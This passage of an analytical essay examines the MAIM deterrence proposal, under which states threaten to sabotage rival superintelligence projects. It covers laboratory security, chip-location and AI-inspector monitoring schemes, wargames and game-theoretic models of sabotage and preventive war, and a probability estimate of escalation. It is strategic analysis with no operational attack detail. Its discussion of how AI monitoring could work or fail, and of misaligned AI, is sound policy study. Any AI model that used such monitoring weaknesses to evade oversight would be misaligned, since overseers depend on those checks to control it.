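Barnett and Scher mention two more cases, the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. Of the two countries, only North Korea got the bomb. They also observe that past sabotage has typically taken place in wartime. None of these targets was a nuclear-armed great power with a large commercial AI industry, so the record is better evidence of what sabotage can damage than of whether a government would risk ordering it against such a power.

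### The security window

Barnett and Scher also point out that MAIM needs laboratories secure enough to keep out non-state actors but not rival states. The range of security levels that would do this depends on how much more capable a great power's spies are than the best criminals. AI could narrow that gap by giving criminals abilities that only states have now, and a laboratory that kept criminals out would then keep out many states as well. If AI instead helps defenders more than attackers, rivals may be unable to observe the project at all.

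Some developers choose to publish their models' weights. DeepSeek did so with R1, and people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from a single platform by September 2025, according to Scientific American. Any government can examine such a model, but so can any terrorist. Because publication comes after training, it also doesn't show rivals what a laboratory is building next.

American companies with closed models were probably too easy to steal from in 2025, when Hendrycks and Khoja called their information "robustly accessible to well-resourced nations". Weak security helps MAIM for now because it lets states monitor their rivals' AI projects. Of the conditions MAIM depends on, it is also the most likely to change, since a company can tighten its security faster than anyone can build a datacenter underground, and investors, customers and the government all want tighter security.

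The defender of MAIM in the comments concedes that limited visibility and uncertainty about whether an attack would work "make MAIM less stable than MAD". The commenter says these don't seem to be problems yet, because security is terrible and there are few frontier datacenters, but states will eventually have to deal with them. Hendrycks and Khoja are less frank in their September reply, saying only that MAD also survived when its assumptions didn't fully hold. On the commenter's account, MAIM's current stability depends on two conditions that nobody planned and many people are working to change.

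Barnett and Scher argue that states must be able to detect and respond to a dangerous project faster than its owner can complete a breakout, a secret advance beyond the permitted level of AI. If a breakout takes four months, and rivals need three months to recognise it and two more to agree on a response and carry it out, they will be a month too late. Rivals can recognise a breakout sooner if monitoring improves, as it did under the Treaty on Open Skies, which let countries fly reconnaissance over one another's territory. States can also make a breakout take longer by dismantling datacenters and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington treaty of 1922. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that with enough of these measures the regime would resemble the internationally controlled "off switch" for AI that they prefer.

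Monitoring technology is not yet ready for the role the proposal gives it. Hendrycks and Khoja name two methods, location verification for chips and AI-assisted datacenter inspections, and describe the situation so far as "early yet promising". Location verification would make a secret datacenter harder to hide, and Barnett and Scher think tracking every AI chip from now on would make one much less likely. But a chip's location does not reveal what it is computing, which was the difficulty in Arnold's example of the cloud service.

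AI inspectors could in principle examine a laboratory's work, report whether it had broken an agreed limit, and pass on nothing else. Barnett and Scher think something similar is likely possible for domestic surveillance, using AI monitors whose memories the operators wipe afterwards. If this worked between rival states, they could monitor each other without stealing secrets, which would answer Arnold's complaint about espionage. But both governments would have to trust the inspector, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. Arnold objects that Hendrycks and colleagues are relying on tools that do not exist and might arrive only after AI has passed the critical thresholds. Agreements to reverse progress would be even harder to check, because a state cannot easily prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, even if it dismantles a datacenter in front of witnesses.

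## Games, models and estimates: would the threats lead to war?

Under MAIM, a state that suspects its rival is close to superintelligence has a reason to attack before it is sure. Rehman and colleagues warned that this would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other's laboratories "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

Simple arithmetic with made-up numbers shows why the trigger could be so light. Let p be the chance that the rival is close, L the loss from being dominated, and C the cost of attacking, including the risk of war. A state that goes by averages attacks if

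pL > C.

If L is 100 and C is 10, any suspicion above 10% is enough for a state to act. A state acting on a suspicion just above 10% would be wrong about nine times in ten. The rule leaves out the option of waiting for better intelligence, but waiting is only attractive if the rival is unlikely to finish in the meantime.

In the AI Frontiers critique, Arnold describes how such fears could feed on each other. Each government expects to be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it reasons that it had better attack first, and each knows that the other is reasoning the same way. Nuclear strategists worry about this kind of spiral because a first strike might destroy the missiles that the enemy would fire back. But a strike on a datacenter leaves the enemy's missiles and hackers untouched. The defender of MAIM who commented under Wildeford and Delaney's post similarly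 argues that sabotaging a rival's project would not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours. A government therefore gains little protection by attacking first. A government whose project was sabotaged might still retaliate to keep its rival from pulling ahead during repairs, and the two sides would then trade sabotage. Arnold's spiral is a greater danger near the end of a race, when a nearly finished system might be able to disable the other side's forces.

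Wildeford and Delaney worry about almost the opposite, that threats of retaliation would deter the saboteur. They describe an alternative strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and hides their progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without strong coordination on red lines and escalation ladders. Such a promise raises C in the arithmetic above. If C were 60, a rival would hold back from sabotage until its suspicion passed 60%.

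One objection is that attacks carry so little risk that states would launch them on a hunch. Another is that attacks are so dangerous that nobody would believe a threat to launch them. Both can be right only if they apply to different kinds of attack. Covert cyber sabotage may carry so little risk that it happens often, while missile strikes may be too dangerous to threaten credibly. In that case, a war would be more likely to grow out of sabotage that one side misjudged than out of a deliberate decision to bomb datacenters.

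### What the threats add to a race

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, which is also their reply to complaints about poor intelligence. They argue that rational states would escalate anyway without cooperative measures. Russia, for example, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. On this view, escalation ladders and verification reduce an existing danger.

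*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) supports the first part of this reply. It lists preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, with "catastrophic" defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. A country that expects AGI to let its rival dominate it has a reason to attack whether or not anyone has published a doctrine about it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more cautious about deterrence. They recommend international cooperation instead of racing, and say only that "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" could help.

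The fair comparison is therefore between a race with organised threats and a race without them. Verification would help by making each side's estimate of p more accurate. Other parts of the proposal would keep datacenters exposed and away from cities, which makes sabotage easier. There would probably be more sabotage, but each act would be less likely to start a war. If, without any arrangement, there were a 10% chance of an attack and half of such attacks led to war, the risk of war would be 5%. If MAIM raised the chance of an attack to 40% but only one attack in ten led to war, the risk would be 4%. If one in five did, it would be 8%. MAIM could also lower the risk by discouraging some bids for dominance, but Hendrycks and Khoja give no estimate of either effect.

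Whether the threats would lead to war depends largely on whether each side would recognise limited sabotage as limited. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, recalls a closed-door crisis simulation between Americans and Chinese in which the American team thought it was signalling restraint and the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This is a single case and did not involve an AI race, but if one side can misread restraint in this way, it could also mistake a damaged training run for the start of a war. An escalation ladder that both sides had discussed beforehand would reduce this risk.

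The reply also assumes that governments already have the fears that MAIM relies on. Mazarr finds that neither government seems to think this way so far. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Delaney says it would make sense for anyone who favours MAIM to raise China's concern about a race to superintelligence. A more frightened China could threaten sabotage more credibly, which might deter the United States, but it would also be more likely to start a preventive war, adding to the danger that MAIM's advocates want to manage.

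In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with RAND, Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when rivals are most likely to miscalculate. She concludes that faster development could improve stability. MAIM is meant to prolong this period by some years. If each year carried a 3% chance of a mistaken attack, the total risk would be about 9% over three years and 26% over ten. The extra years would be worthwhile only if states used them to reduce the yearly risk or to make superintelligence much safer.

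### Exercises and formal models

Nobody has observed a sabotage contest between AI powers, so analysts have used role-playing exercises. In the MIRI essay, Abecassis describes two, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects continued more slowly, and the situation was stable. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes halted AI development.

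Abecassis calls this a limited sample. The organisers of an exercise also decide, through their rules or rulings, how much damage an attack does, so the failure to halt development partly reflects the organisers' assumptions. The players' readiness to use covert sabotage is more informative, although they had nothing real to lose.

Players went further in another game, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). The game's developers found that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and said this concern had been rising over time. The exercises didn't produce a single outcome, but in both accounts players attacked AI projects despite the risk of escalation.

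Formal models have the advantage that anyone can inspect their assumptions. Many start from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer neither racing to both racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lay out a version to criticise the case for racing. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They warn that only the order of these numbers matters.

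Taking the numbers literally, suppose the prospect of sabotage under MAIM subtracts 1.5 from the value of racing. Racing alone is then worth 2.5, less than the 3 for mutual restraint, so neither state wants to race first. But if the other is already racing, joining in is worth 0.5 and holding back is worth 0. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable. The threat would have to subtract more than 2 to make holding back the better choice whatever the other state does.

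Root's 2026 paper for RAND, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, includes sabotage as a policy in the game. The United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but in the single-round version the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising because repetition usually makes cooperation easier by letting players punish a betrayal later. Root finds conditions for cooperation only after adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing goals its makers did not intend).

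Root's game supports the forecast that states would sabotage each other. It gives much less support to the hope that the threat of sabotage would deter them from racing. Its players sabotage each other as a matter of policy, but if deterrence worked, neither side would have to carry out its threat.

Other models give more hopeful results. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find that cooperation can be stable if the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Fear of the technology then sustains cooperation, as the threat of sabotage did in the example above. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

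Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disputes that fear would be enough once a race is under way. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe and I the cost of the investment. If the winner takes everything, the first state to deploy AGI can expect

πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the state that waits can expect

−(1 − π)D.

A catastrophe would hit both states, so the term containing D is the same in each line and cancels when a state compares them. So deploying first is better whenever πV > I, no matter how bad the catastrophe would be.

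If π is 0.5, I is 10 and D is 100, a state prefers to deploy first once V passes 20, even though it can expect a loss from doing so until V passes 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At V = 60, for instance, the expected loss is 30 from deploying and 50 from waiting. Doubling D raises the upper boundary to 220 and leaves the lower one at 20. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* explains the argument in plain language and concludes that the logic of MAD "dissolves".

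Tan's result is less damaging to MAIM than it sounds, because "preemption" in the model means deploying AGI first. The players cannot attack each other's projects, and a state that waits has to assume that its rival will deploy. If they could attack, a state at V = 60 might disable the rival's project and then deploy nothing itself. It would prefer this to deploying if the attack worked and reduced its payoff by less than 30. Tan's result is therefore a reason to want some additional restraint, which sabotage might provide. But if an attack were likely to start a major war, it would probably reduce the state's payoff by more than 30, and the state would deploy its unsafe system instead.

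Tan's analysis of verification is more troubling for Hendrycks and Khoja, who expect verification to make deterrence more stable. Reliable monitoring calms both sides while neither is close to AGI. Near the end of the race, however, monitoring can show the laggard that it is about to lose, and the laggard may then rush to deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Under MAIM, it might attack instead.

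Tan recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. With the numbers above, guaranteeing the loser about 45% of it would eliminate the suicide region. But a state with a decisive advantage could break that promise. Delaney considers a related safeguard, in which American developers would build their AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any successor without the same restriction. Delaney doubts that the United States would restrict itself that much.

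### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's review gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would no longer be a great power. If China does expect this, Delaney estimates a 60% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months and, if they do, a 60% chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that every step of the argument holds.

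The first row below is Delaney's, and the others show how the result changes with different inputs.

| China expects disempowerment | China then attacks | The US then yields | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| 70% | 60% | 40% | 17% |
| 70% | 40% | 40% | 11% |
| 70% | 80% | 80% | 45% |

Each figure is conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying them is valid even if the steps are related. But it would be a mistake to change one figure without reconsidering the others. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. A credible American threat of severe retaliation would therefore lower both the second and third figures, as in the fourth row. Both would rise if Chinese leaders came to think that the United States would yield.

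The same numbers imply a 42% chance of serious sabotage, and a 17% chance that serious sabotage occurs and the United States then refuses to back down. The 17% is only a rough guide to the risk of war, because it includes cases of limited retaliation and cases where the American project carries on at protected sites. Still, Delaney's estimates imply that about two in five serious sabotage campaigns would leave the two countries in an open confrontation.

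Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics slow AI development by at least six months, but by Delaney's own definition of the second step, that chance is 42%. The 25% is the chance of both a delay and a subsequent American retreat. Delaney also acknowledges that Washington might expect to be stopped and never race, so China would have no need to attack. That is the best outcome for MAIM, but the calculation omits it. All three inputs are one analyst's judgment, so the estimate is most useful for showing where people disagree.

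### How decisive would the advantage be?

The first input depends partly on whether superintelligence would let one country dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney cite the small American lead and the ease of stealing models as reasons for doubt, and argue that rivals could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate after a first strike. Delaney adds in a later review that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. Even an exotic attack, such as swarms of tiny drones that jam missile launchers, would probably miss some launchers, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation.

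Mazarr expects progress to be gradual and uneven. He argues that scientists would still have to validate discoveries and factories would still have to make the products, so many advantages would take years to have any practical effect. He also thinks fields such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into dominance. This answers the small-gap argument well but the theft argument less well, though China might have too little computing power to keep up even with stolen models. The nuclear argument is the hardest for them to answer, because faster research does not by itself find every submarine or build the weapons to sink it. A recursion might eventually solve those problems, but the trailing country would have more time to notice and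 respond.

However, China's decision will depend on what its leaders believe. Delaney points out that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They could be taken by surprise, or they could become alarmed about an advantage that never arrives. Delaney also thinks a change that took months to years would give China both the reason and the time to act.

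A state would be less tempted to attack if it were confident that its nuclear force would survive. If that confidence lowered L from 100 to 30 in the earlier arithmetic, with C still at 10, the state would need a suspicion above 33% to attack, up from 10%. Securing nuclear forces against AI could therefore reduce the pressure to strike first without anyone having to monitor an AI laboratory.

### Resilience as an alternative

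Mazarr's alternative, called Resilient Equilibrium, begins with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also collect better intelligence, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society harder to disrupt. Mazarr considers this last part the most important. It includes protecting power grids, improving cybersecurity and practising how to work with damaged systems. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the two countries.

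In their AGI Rideout strategy, Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They do not intend the strategy to win the race or slow it down.

Much of this is compatible with MAIM. A country can protect its hospitals, power stations and nuclear forces while leaving its largest AI datacenters exposed, which would lower L without weakening a rival's ability to stop a recursion. The two proposals conflict over the AI infrastructure itself, which Mazarr would harden and disperse, because MAIM depends on that infrastructure staying vulnerable.

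Each side's argument is sound if its view of superintelligence is right. If progress is gradual and uneven, a rival loses little by leaving a hardened American project alone, and both countries are safer when attacks are pointless. If a recursion can bring dominance within months, hardening removes the rival's last means of stopping it, and a promise not to exploit the result offers the rival very little protection. Even then, the finished defences might deter an attack. The danger would be greatest while the United States was still building them, because a rival that feared being shut out would know it was running out of time to strike.
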